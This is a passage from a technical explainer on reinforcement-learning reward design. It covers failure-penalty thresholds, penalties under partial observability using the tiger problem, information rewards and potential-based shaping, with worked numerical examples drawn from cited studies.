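- The agent acts on the exact optimal values.

The second assumption often fails in models with smooth dynamics, where a system just outside the kernel can delay failure arbitrarily long, although real systems don't behave that way. The theorem also covers only a failure rate of zero, and no penalty can reliably hold an agent to a chosen rate above zero. The guarantee weakens further if the agent cannot tell which state it is in.

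Massiani and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a robot on a shelf. The robot can drive along the shelf or over its edge, and if it drives over the edge it falls for a while before it hits the ground and breaks. The reward is deliberately misleading: −1 per unit of time on the shelf, +1 per unit of time while falling, and 0 at the far end of the shelf and on the ground. A robot at the edge must choose between a drive to the far end, which takes 5 units of time in their example, and the fall. Their formula for the threshold gives these values:

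| Duration of the fall | Horizon τ | Threshold P* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 59 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | no discounting | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 295 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Without discounting, the drive gives a total reward of −5 and the fall gives 1 before the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 6. A very short horizon raises this threshold to 59 because the crash comes at the end of the fall and is heavily discounted. The threshold is also slightly higher at a long horizon than at a moderate one, because the negative reward from the whole drive then counts. When safe behaviour brings ongoing negative reward, lengthening the horizon therefore lowers the required penalty only up to a point.

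In the last row, the robot receives the penalty as soon as it crosses the edge, which lowers the threshold to 1 however long the fall would have lasted. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. For the car, that would mean a penalty for driving too fast to stop in time, if the designer can tell when that is the case. This is usually better than a huge penalty for the collision itself.

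The task's other rewards can also raise the threshold. In a second example, a satellite must hold a fixed distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward is 1 for resting at the target point, any penalty above zero is enough, because the satellite must stay safe to earn the reward. Massiani and colleagues then tried two substitutes of the kind designers use to make learning easier. One rewarded the satellite for being near the target distance at any speed, which raised the threshold to 111. The other made the reward negative for high speed and thruster use, which raised it to 136.

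The first substitute also rewards satellites that are passing the target too fast to be saved, and the second reduces the value of safe states where the satellite must move quickly or fire its thruster. In general, positive rewards inside the viability kernel and negative rewards outside it never raise the threshold, while the reverse can raise it greatly. The designer rarely knows exactly where the kernel ends, but may know some states that are certainly inside or outside it.

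### When outcomes are random

If actions can go wrong by chance, there may be no state from which the agent can be certain of avoiding failure. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to extend to random disturbances as long as some policy can withstand all of them. If no policy can, a penalty can at most lead the agent to the policy with the lowest probability of failure.

The penalty then works only through differences in that probability. In the earlier example, the slow route succeeds with probability 0.99 and the quick one with probability 0.9, but the slow route takes 20 more steps, so it is better only when P exceeds about 212. If the slow route succeeded with probability 0.91, the threshold would be 1990. As the difference in probability approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit.

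In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random dynamics, which runs into this difficulty. They call an action unsafe if it leads to failure with probability at least p even under the best later actions, and safe if that probability is below p. They assume that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q, and they note that q cannot be greater than p. Their last step divides by qγᴴ − p, which is negative under their own conditions. The division therefore reverses the inequality, and with rewards between 0 and 1, no positive C satisfies the condition they started from. Because a safe action's probability of failure may be just below p and an unsafe action's just above it, a usable bound needs a minimum gap between the two probabilities.

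Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build such a gap into their threshold, which they call the Minmax penalty. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, and they look for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe for any task rewards within given limits. There is no discounting, and every episode ends in a safe goal or in an unsafe state. Two properties of the environment enter the formula:

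- The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it.
- The controllability K measures how much the choice of policy matters for safety. For each pair of policies, it takes the largest difference in the probability of a safe ending from any state, and then the smallest such value over all pairs.

K is 1 in a deterministic task and falls towards 0 as chance takes over. The Minmax penalty in the 2023 version is

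P = (r_max − r_min) · D / K

or the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is larger. The numerator is the most that one policy can gain over another before the episode ends, and dividing by K compensates for the small effect the agent has on its own safety.

A chain of four states illustrates the formula. From the start, the first action leads to an unsafe state with probability p and otherwise to a middle state. The second action reverses these probabilities. From the middle state, each step reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1. When p = 0, the first action leads to the goal in two steps, for a return of −2, and the second leads straight to the unsafe state, so the penalty must exceed 2.

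Each action leads either to the penalty P or to the route through the middle state, which takes 1 + 1/(1 − p) steps on average. The first action makes failure less likely, so for any p below 0.5 it is better whenever P exceeds that average. The chain has diameter 2 and controllability 1 − 2p, so the Minmax formula gives 2/(1 − 2p).

| p | Exact threshold in the chain | Minmax formula (2023) |
|---|---|---|
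| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 10 |

The penalty given by the formula is always sufficient here. But the 2023 theorem also states that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, and the chain is a counterexample. With p = 0.25, a penalty of 3 already makes the safer action optimal.

Later versions drop the claim. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a revision presented as a poster, uses the diameter and the controllability only to give a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty. It also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does so efficiently in large environments. The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), proposes a practical algorithm, and its abstract no longer mentions an exact bound.

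The algorithm does not require D or K. During training, the agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses their difference as the penalty. In a deterministic task, this difference replaces (r_max − r_min) · D. In a stochastic task, it is too small at first, but each accidental failure lowers the lowest estimate, which raises the penalty. The method adds no setting for the designer to tune, but it depends on value estimates that may be poor early in training.

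### Conditions on all the rewards together

A failure penalty that seems large enough by itself can still be the wrong size relative to the completion bonus. In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) derive joint conditions on all parts of the reward. A group of agents must reach a target region before a deadline, at the lowest total cost in time or fuel, without violating a constraint such as a minimum distance. The reward combines a completion bonus B, a failure penalty P, a running cost with weight m, and a guidance reward with weight β that increases as the agents approach the target. An episode ends when the agents reach the target, violate the constraint or run out of time.

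Without discounting, the optimal policy under this reward also solves the original constrained problem if

P > B, β = 0 and mS < B

where S is the highest total cost, over all starts and targets, of a policy that satisfies every constraint. The last condition ensures that finishing always has a positive return, whereas running out of time has a return of zero or less. Violating the constraint also has a negative return, with one exception. If an agent reaches its target and collides on the same step, it receives both B and −P, so P must be larger than B to make this a bad outcome.

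These conditions are mild because the theorem involves no randomness. Obstacle, where the bonus equals the trap penalty, nearly meets them, but its moves vary in length, so the theorem cannot be used to determine how safely an optimal agent crosses that grid.

Setting β to zero removes the guidance that helps an agent find the target in the first place, and S is unknown at the start. Ni and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem first, in which the agents only have to arrive as early as possible. The running cost drops out, and a discount factor below 1 makes early arrival better. The penalty must now satisfy

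P > B · γ^(t_c − t_max)

where t_c is the shortest possible time to the target if the agents ignore the constraint, and t_max is the deadline. In other words, the penalty at the last possible moment must outweigh the bonus at the earliest. With t_c = 20 and t_max = 100, the penalty has to be 2.2 times the bonus for γ = 0.99, but about 4,600 times the bonus for γ = 0.9. The exponential growth is the same as in the earlier thresholds.

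This second theorem allows some guidance, but very little. If the guidance reward lies between −1 and 1, the bonus is 1000, γ is 0.99 and the deadline is 100 steps, β must stay below 0.029. All the guidance in an episode then adds up to less than 3.

In the full procedure, the agents first learn to reach the target without the constraint, which gives t_c. They then learn to arrive quickly while respecting the constraint, which gives S. Finally, they learn the full task with β = 0, starting from the policies they already have. In a standard simulation of moving particles, agents trained this way satisfied the constraints more often, and at lower cost, than agents trained with the simulation's original rewards or with weights that broke the conditions. The procedure requires two extra rounds of training and assumes noiseless motion.

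### What an oversized penalty costs during training

The threshold theorems describe an agent that has finished learning, for which a penalty of a million works as well as one just above P*. During training, however, the size of the penalty affects whether the agent ever finds the optimal policy.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the effect of penalty size in a small grid where an agent has to get around a wall and reach a goal without stepping in lava. The reward is +1 for the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a random action replaces the agent's own with probability 0.25. They trained agents with lava penalties between 0 and 5. With small penalties, agents often ended up in the lava, which made their episodes short. Large penalties reduced the failure rate but lengthened the training needed to reach a stable policy. The penalty their algorithm learned was between these extremes and gave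 a low failure rate with moderate training time. When they varied the probability of a random action from 0 to 0.5, the learned penalty increased with it. The failure rate also rose, because the agent starts next to the lava and no penalty can prevent every random step into it.

Large corrections to the value estimates are a likely cause of the slower learning. With the learning rate of 0.1 used here, one accidental step into lava with a penalty of 5 can lower an estimate by 0.5, half the reward for reaching the goal. The agent needs many more visits before such jumps average out. The slower learning can't be due to a neural network, because the agent in this grid stores a separate value for every state and action.

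Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off with their simulated robots when they fixed C by hand. A larger C led to substantially fewer failures during training, but the robots learned to move forward more slowly. If failures during training do real damage, that may be a good trade-off.

A large penalty can do the most harm early in training. In the two-route example, a skilled agent needs a penalty above 212 to choose the safer route, but an untrained agent that succeeds in only 30% of its attempts already does better by waiting when the penalty is 133. A penalty large enough to make the skilled agent choose the safer route therefore stops the untrained agent from practising.

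Neural networks add another difficulty, because many algorithms train them to minimise the squared error of their value estimates. An error of 10% on a value of −1000 adds 10,000 to the squared error, while confusing two safe routes whose values differ by 1 adds about 1, so the network mostly learns to predict the penalty. It also tends to smooth out the sharp drop in value at the edge of the viability kernel, as happened with the racing car of Honda and colleagues. Massiani and colleagues point out that their proof no longer applies in that case, because changing the values of doomed states also changes the estimates for safe ones. They consider it an open question whether a finite penalty guarantees safety for a policy represented by a network.

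One way around the problem is to introduce the penalty late. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach some regions and avoid others. They found that penalties made it harder for the policies to converge, so they added them only once an agent could reach its goals. The penalty for each worse kind of behaviour is a fixed multiple of the one before. In a deterministic task, this multiple is the number of extra steps the agent will accept to avoid a bad region, so a designer can set it by deciding how long a detour is acceptable. But the penalties grow quickly. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a multiple of 50, the penalty is 5 for passing through an undesired region, 250 for passing through a forbidden one, and 12,500 for the worst kind of ending. Leahy and colleagues report that smaller multiples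 than their proofs require usually work in practice and speed up learning.

When a penalty works, the policy becomes safer and produces fewer examples of failure as training goes on. The agent's estimate of which states are dangerous then becomes less accurate, which can make the policy less safe again. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a key obstacle to reaching zero violations. Raising the penalty P does not supply the missing examples, so a designer who sees failures return late in training should check how many recent failures the agent has learned from before increasing P.

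## What changes when the agent cannot see the true state?

The thresholds for the failure penalty P assume that the agent knows its state. An agent that has only a belief about its state weights the penalty by the probability of failure, which it can often lower by observing longer before it acts. The size of the penalty then determines how sure the agent must be to act.

### The tiger problem

The standard example comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1. It hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side otherwise.

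Each sound multiplies the odds in favour of one side by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. Two opposite sounds cancel, so the belief depends only on the lead n, the number of sounds from one side minus the number from the other:

b = 5.67ⁿ / (1 + 5.67ⁿ)

If b is the probability that the tiger is on the side with more sounds, opening the other door has an expected reward of 10b − P(1 − b), where P is the penalty for opening the tiger's door (100 in the original problem).

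| Lead n | Belief b | Chance of the tiger | Value at P = 100 | Value at P = 1000 | Value at P = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 15% | −6.5 | −141.5 | −1,491.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 3.0% | 6.7 | −20.5 | −292 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 0.55% | 9.4 | 4.5 | −44.7 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 0.097% | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.3 |

Opening has a positive value when the odds b/(1 − b) exceed P/10. This requires a belief above 0.909 for P = 100, 0.990 for P = 1000 and 0.999 for P = 10,000. The lead in sounds must exceed ln(P/10)/ln(5.67), so each tenfold increase in P raises the required lead by about 1.3. If the agent heard correctly only 65% of the time, each tenfold increase would raise it by 3.7.

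Even when opening a door has positive value, listening again may be better if another sound adds more value than the reward lost to listening. Suppose the episode ends when the agent opens a door. An agent that waits for a lead of k listens k(2b − 1)/0.7 times on average, where b is the belief at that lead. For each penalty, the best lead is the one that maximizes the value of opening minus the reward lost to listening.

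| Penalty P | Best lead | Average number of sounds | Chance of the tiger | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.55% | 5.2 |
| 1000 | 4 | 5.7 | 0.097% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.017% | 1.1 |

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, tested this version with a planner that computes exact beliefs and looks six steps ahead. With P = 100, the planner listened 4.28 times on average, chose the right door in 99.5% of 5,000 episodes, and had a mean return of 5.15. These values are almost identical to those in the first row. Its behavior changed smoothly when they varied the penalty from 1 to 500.

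In the original problem, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the agent keeps playing. The best lead there is only two, because waiting for a third sound raises the return per door but delays the next door, and the average return per step falls from 1.08 to 0.98. Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent that hears correctly only 65% of the time needs a lead of five. The agent opens a door at nearly the same belief in both cases, 0.970 with a lead of two and 0.957 with a lead of five.

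Discounting also makes the agent stop listening sooner. With γ = 0.9, Cooper and Velasquez's planner listened 2.75 times on average, which fits a lead of two. In theory, stopping at that lead raises the chance of meeting the tiger from 0.55% to 3%, although only 1% of their 500 test episodes ended that way.

A learning agent has to find the right lead from experience, which again takes longer when the penalty is large. At P = 1,000, a lead of four returns 3.1 more on average than a lead of three. But a single failure changes an episode's return by about 1,000, so the agent needs about 2,800 episodes with each lead before the difference reaches two standard errors. At P = 10,000, it needs about 10,600 episodes with each lead to distinguish a lead of five from a lead of four.

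The penalty also influences the agent's actions only through its belief, so it is less effective when the belief is wrong. If the agent assumes that it hears correctly 95% of the time when the true figure is 85%, then with P = 100 it opens a door at a lead of two. It expects to meet the tiger in 0.3% of episodes but meets it in 3%. Cooper and Velasquez gave their agents accuracy figures that were wrong by up to 0.15. In the tiger problem, the success rate stayed above 96.7%, but overestimating the accuracy did more harm than underestimating it, because agents that overestimated it acted on too little evidence. A trained agent can make the same mistake if the sensors in its simulator are more accurate than the real ones.

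### The penalty as a price of risk

The agent can never be certain which door is safe, however many sounds it hears, so the only policies that never fail are those that never open a door. A shield that blocked every action that might fail would therefore keep both doors closed.

A zero-failure threshold means something different when the agent cannot see the true state. Suppose the agent can leave at any time with a return of zero from then on. As the penalty P rises, the agent waits for a larger lead and fails less often, until P reaches about 47,300. At that point, the best plan loses 8.6 in reward from listening and gains the same amount on average from opening. Above it, the agent does best to leave at once, so it never fails but also never does the task. If the agent cannot leave, and there is neither a time limit nor discounting, no finite penalty brings the failure rate to zero, because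 listening forever would lose an unlimited amount of reward.

The agent gives up at a much lower P when information is scarce. If only two sounds are available and they agree, the belief is 0.970. Opening is then worthwhile only when P is below about 321. Before hearing the sounds, the agent gives up when P is above about 232, because listening to both reduces its reward by 2 even if they disagree, which happens a quarter of the time.

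Where every useful policy carries some risk, the penalty therefore determines how much return the agent will give up to reduce that risk. With P = 1000, one extra percentage point of failure risk lowers the expected return by about 10, so the agent will listen up to ten more times to avoid it. The designer controls the resulting failure rate only indirectly. In the tiger problem, the best lead changes from three to four at P ≈ 316 and from four to five at P ≈ 1,790. A designer who wants a failure rate of 0.2% gets 0.55% with P just below 316 and 0.097% with P just above it.

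Massiani and colleagues' threshold theorem assumes that failure is avoidable. When it isn't, they recommend limiting the risk of failure instead of penalising failure. They expect a penalty to produce a worse policy than the best one within that limit.

### Memory that merges safe and unsafe histories

To wait for a lead, the agent has to keep count of the sounds it hears. Kaelbling and colleagues represent the optimal policy as a plan graph, a finite-state controller in which each sound leads to another node. An agent that opens a door at a lead of k needs 2k − 1 listening nodes, so raising P from 100 to 10,000 in the one-door version increases the number of listening nodes from five to nine. Hudák and colleagues point out that, in general, an optimal policy for a POMDP may need infinite memory.

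An agent with too little memory has to treat different histories alike. Suppose it remembers only its last two sounds and opens a door when they agree. It then acts the same way after "left, left" and after "right, left, left". The first history gives a belief of 0.970 and the second only 0.85, because one left sound cancels the right one. With P = 100, opening is worth 6.7 after the first and −6.5 after the second. This agent meets the tiger in 4.8% of episodes, compared with 3.0% for an agent that waits until one side leads by two sounds. A larger penalty doesn't help the agent tell the histories apart, because it lowers the value of opening after both.

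Recurrent networks can keep a count, and they often perform much better than networks without memory. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) trained agents to choose drug doses for simulated patients. With full observations, memory made little difference. When the observations were noisy and incomplete, the best recurrent agent's return fell only from 389 to 380, and both recurrent agents did far better than the ones without memory.

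But a network with memory may not learn to use it well. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) trained agents to break into simulated computer networks, where a scan carries a smaller penalty than an attempted attack. The best policy is to scan, remember the results and then choose the matching attack. The agent with an LSTM did scan, but it did not learn a good representation of its history. The study concluded that the task required neither an LSTM nor a transformer. A designer who sees reckless behaviour should test the agent's memory before raising the penalty for that behaviour, because a low penalty for observing is of little use if the agent forgets what it observed.

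### Late penalties and early missed observations

Suppose a robot passes a warning sign on step 5 without reading it and drives into a hole on step 40. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty discounted back to step 5 is still 70% of its full size, so discounting is not the main difficulty.

When an algorithm updates each value estimate from the next one, the penalty at step 40 affects the estimate at step 5 only through the estimates in between. If the robot's memory doesn't record whether it read the sign, those estimates average the runs in which it did with those in which it didn't. Reading the sign then seems to make no difference, and because stopping to read it slightly reduces the reward, doing so looks like a mistake. Raising the penalty P can compensate for discounting, but it lowers the estimate for both kinds of run equally, so reading the sign still seems to make no difference.

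The learning algorithm can go wrong even when a good policy needs no memory. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a small control problem that can be solved exactly. The agent has to keep an observed quantity near zero while a hidden quantity keeps pushing it away. The best policy that uses only the current observation does 10.4% worse on the control objective than the best possible controller. But a standard algorithm settles on a response that is 15 times too strong and does 35% worse than that policy.

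The value estimates can depend only on the observed quantity, so the algorithm attributes variation caused by the hidden quantity to the observed one. At the best simple policy, this makes the estimated cost rise about 15 times too steeply as the observed quantity moves away from zero, so the agent learns to react too strongly. Gözel started six training runs at the best simple policy, and all six moved away from it.

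Adding memory didn't help in Gözel's deep learning experiments, though Gözel does not claim that it never would. It helped to add up the actual rewards over more steps before relying on an estimate. The problem has no failure states, so the experiments don't directly test late penalties. Still, the same change would help the robot, because an algorithm that adds up 36 actual rewards starting at step 5 includes the penalty directly.

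### Rewards computed from the hidden state

The designer can compute rewards from the simulator's true state, as in the dense version of Obstacle. This can cause problems if the agent also receives its latest reward as an input, because the reward then acts as an extra sensor for that state.

Suppose a designer tries to speed up learning in the tiger problem by adding a reward of 0.1 for each step towards the prize door. An agent that can observe its rewards takes one step, checks whether it received the 0.1, and can infer where the tiger is. It succeeds every time in training without listening. Once deployed, it no longer observes rewards and has not learned to locate the tiger by listening.

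A similar problem arises when an agent learns by copying a teacher that sees the full state. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that the student generally cannot attain the teacher's best policy. A teacher that sees the tiger opens the prize door immediately, so a student that copies it learns to open a door without listening, and its expected return is −45.

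If the agent never receives the reward as an input, hidden information can still shape its policy during training, but the policy cannot respond when that information changes. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars. The policy had no memory and observed only the arm's position and speed and the target. It could learn where the pillars were because they stood in nearly the same places in every episode, but it could not observe their radius. Hao trained the policy with a pillar radius of 3 cm and tested it with larger ones. The arm could pass through the pillars but incurred a penalty for each step inside.

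| Reward | Clearance at 3 cm | Safe success at 3 cm | At 4 cm | At 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 plus penalties for closeness and height | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making the collision penalty 25 times larger had almost no effect on the clearance. A path 1 mm from a pillar and a path 50 mm from it both avoid the penalty, and the closer path is shorter. With the penalty 50 times larger, collisions at the training radius fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, but only two of the ten trained agents still succeeded at least half the time at 5.5 cm. The closeness penalty, which applies within 8 cm of a pillar's surface, produced a safety margin in all 30 training runs but made paths about 19% longer.

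However, the arm does not adapt its margin to the pillars. It follows the same path whatever their radius, so each extra millimetre of radius reduces the clearance by a millimetre. A collision penalty does not train an agent to prepare for dangers larger than those it met in training. The designer has to add the extra margin through the reward or vary the danger during training.

### Rewards for information

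A reward can also depend on the agent's belief. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) introduced the ρ-POMDP, which replaces the usual reward R(s, a) with a function ρ(b, a) of the belief and the action. An ordinary POMDP is the special case where ρ(b, a) is the belief-weighted average of R(s, a). Receiving this average instead of the actual reward gives the agent no information about the hidden state beyond its own history, and it doesn't change the expected return of any policy.

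The new possibility is to pay for certainty. One of their examples is

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

where |S| is the number of states. The sum is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. In the tiger problem this reward is 0 when the agent has no idea where the tiger is, 0.39 after one sound, 0.80 at a lead of two and 0.99 at a lead of four.

Araya-López and colleagues defend rewarding information against the objection that it is only ever a means, so a well-defined task should not need to reward it. They point out that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. A surveillance robot, for example, has to know where things are before anyone has decided what to do about them. They also prove that existing planning methods need only small changes if ρ is convex, which roughly means that it is higher when the agent is nearly certain of the state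 than when it is unsure. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet later developed a tree-search planner that works with any ρ (*Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, 2021).

In tasks that also have an ordinary goal, designers usually combine the task reward with an information reward. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) uses (1 − λ)rˣ + λrᴵ, where rˣ is the task reward, rᴵ is the information reward and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

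How the designer rewards information matters as much as the weight. If the agent receives the reward above on every step, certainty works like a survival reward. With a weight of 2, an agent that is sure where the tiger is earns about 1 per step by continuing to listen, and over a hundred steps this far exceeds the 10 for opening the door. Rewarding only the reduction in entropy avoids this, because the total reward over an episode cannot exceed the initial uncertainty. But this limit holds only while the hidden state stays the same. If the tiger moves between sounds, the agent can lose track of it and earn the reward for finding it again.

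Cooper and Velasquez reward the agent for the expected reduction in entropy and argue for giving this reward a weight of 1 when entropy is measured with natural logarithms. They tested this on a diagnosis task with four possible conditions and two tests, each 80% accurate. The reward is −1 for each test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and −50 for a wrong one. The planner looked three steps ahead.

| Weight on information | Tests per patient | Correct diagnoses | Mean return |
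|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 89.2% | −2.37 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 97.1% | −1.50 |
| 100 | 13.2 | 99.3% | −3.63 |

The return excludes the information reward, so that reward would not help a planner that looked far enough ahead. It helps here because a three-step horizon is too short to capture the value of further tests. With γ = 0.9, the information reward's advantage disappeared.

If the information reward has too large a weight, the agent keeps observing after it knows enough. In a low-stakes task where the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.1 for each observation, a planner with a weight of 50 observed 14 times and was right 99.9% of the time. Its mean return was −0.40, compared with 0.49 for a planner with no information reward, which observed about three times.

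An entropy weight tuned on one task often fails on another. The weight of 100 that gave the most correct diagnoses reduced the return in the tiger problem to 4.13, compared with 5.02 at a weight of 1. According to the formulas for the tiger problem, a weight of 100 at P = 100 raises the best lead from three to four, which lowers the predicted return to 4.19. Raising the penalty above 316 also raises the best lead to four. The designer can relate a penalty to the harm a failure does, but this is much harder to do with an entropy weight.

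Information is also useful to an agent only if it can improve a rewarded decision. Cooper and Velasquez removed the reward for the final choice, leaving only the information reward and the penalty for observing. In the tiger problem, the agent opened a door at random without listening, because listening gains at most 0.27 units of information and carries a penalty of 1. The agent searching for a hidden target on a grid scanned 200 times and never chose a cell.

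Their most telling experiment for safety is an inspection task. The agent tests eight components, each with a 30% chance of being faulty, and loses 50 for missing a fault and 5 for a false alarm. Giving the information reward a weight of 5 raised the share of correct verdicts from 73.0% to 94.9%, but missed faults did not fall, averaging 0.07 per inspection without the information reward and 0.10 with it. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Without the information reward, the planner already avoided the more heavily penalized mistake by declaring doubtful components faulty. Entropy measures uncertainty without regard to the harm a mistake would do, so an agent rewarded for reducing it may use its tests on questions that matter little for safety.

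## Can denser rewards speed up learning without changing the goal?

An extra reward can change which policy is best, as the entropy reward does when its weight is too large. Designers still add them because completion bonuses and failure penalties alone can come too rarely for an agent to learn from. Suppose only one sequence of ten moves leads safely across a grid. A robot that chooses among four directions at random finds it about once in a million episodes. Episodes that reach the time limit all have the same return, whether the robot stopped beside the exit or never left its corner, so the return does not measure how close the robot came to succeeding. Traps are usually easier to find than the exit, so at first the robot learns mostly where not to go.

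### How a progress reward leads to circling

Rewarding progress can give an agent a higher return for never finishing the task. Consider a corridor of four cells, A to D, with an exit after D. Reaching the exit has a reward of 10, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and there is no time limit. The designer adds a reward of 1 for each move towards the exit and nothing for a move away from it. An agent that goes straight from A to the exit has a return of 13.6. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever receives 1 on every second step, for a return of 50.3. The exit reward would have to exceed about 48 for finishing to give the higher return.

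*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a well-known 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

### Potential-based shaping

Circling pays because the agent keeps the reward for progress when it goes back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

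F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. A move to a state with a much higher potential has a positive shaping reward, and moving back has a negative one.

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

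In the corridor, let A, B, C and D have potentials 1, 2, 3 and 4, and let the exit have potential 0.

| Move | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 | 0.980 |
| B to C | 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97 | 0.960 |
| C to D | 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96 | 0.941 |
| D to exit | 0.99 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −3.881 |
| Total | | −1.000 |

The shaping rewards add up to −Φ(A), which is −1. The total is the same if the agent returns from B to A before going to the exit, or if it moves between A and B forever. Shaping therefore lowers the return for finishing directly from 9.7 to 8.7 and the return for endless circling from 0 to −1. The −4 on the last move takes back what the agent gained on the way rather than penalizing success.

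Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward that is not a potential difference can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless it only rescales all the rewards by a positive factor. A designer who knows more about the environment may be able to use other forms of extra reward safely.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The proof fails if the term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on how the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, entering the first adds 990 to the return and entering the second adds 109.9, so the agent chooses the first, even though it has no reward. To prevent this, the potential has to be zero wherever the episode stops. Setting only the shaping reward of the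 last move to zero is not enough, because the potentials of the states just before the end can differ in the same way.

In a safety-critical task, a potential that is not zero when an episode ends can cancel much of the failure penalty. Suppose the designer of Obstacle sets Φ to 100 × (8 − distance to the exit) and forgets to set it to zero at the end. The robot starts eight moves from the exit, and the most dangerous trap is one move from the exit. With no discounting, the robot gets a hidden bonus of 800 for reaching the exit and 700 for falling into that trap, which reduces the effective trap penalty from 1000 to 300. Without shaping, a 20-move attempt beats wandering until the time limit if its probability of success is above 0.46. With the hidden bonuses, a probability above 0.105 is enough, assuming the wandering robot ends up where it started.

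The same condition explains when a constant added to every reward is harmless. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding c to the reward at each step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For c = 1 and γ = 0.99, this potential is −100. Setting it to zero when the episode ends gives the agent an extra reward of 100 on its last step, whether it succeeds or fails. This equals the discounted value of receiving 1 on that step and every later step forever, so the agent no longer gains by prolonging the episode.

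Grześ requires the potential to be zero at a time limit too, as do Müller and Kudenko. This is right if the algorithm treats the value after the limit as zero. An algorithm that handles truncation correctly instead uses its own estimate of the value of the last state, s′. Shaping lowers that estimate by Φ(s′), so the shaping reward must include γΦ(s′) to balance it. If the designer sets Φ(s′) to zero in the shaping reward, the update target is too low by γΦ(s′), which penalizes the agent for being in a promising state when time runs out.

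### Potentials for agents with hidden state

When part of the state is hidden, an agent often makes progress by learning something, without moving. A potential can reward this if it depends on the agent's history or belief. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, used potentials over the sequence of visited states. Their potential is a constant times the number of subgoals achieved so far, so it stays high after the agent leaves a subgoal. With subgoals chosen by human participants, agents learned faster than with the other methods in two navigation tasks and a robot picking task. A simpler potential that was high only at the subgoals themselves did not work well. These tasks were fully observable, but the shaping terms telescope in the same way when the potential depends on histories of observations and actions.

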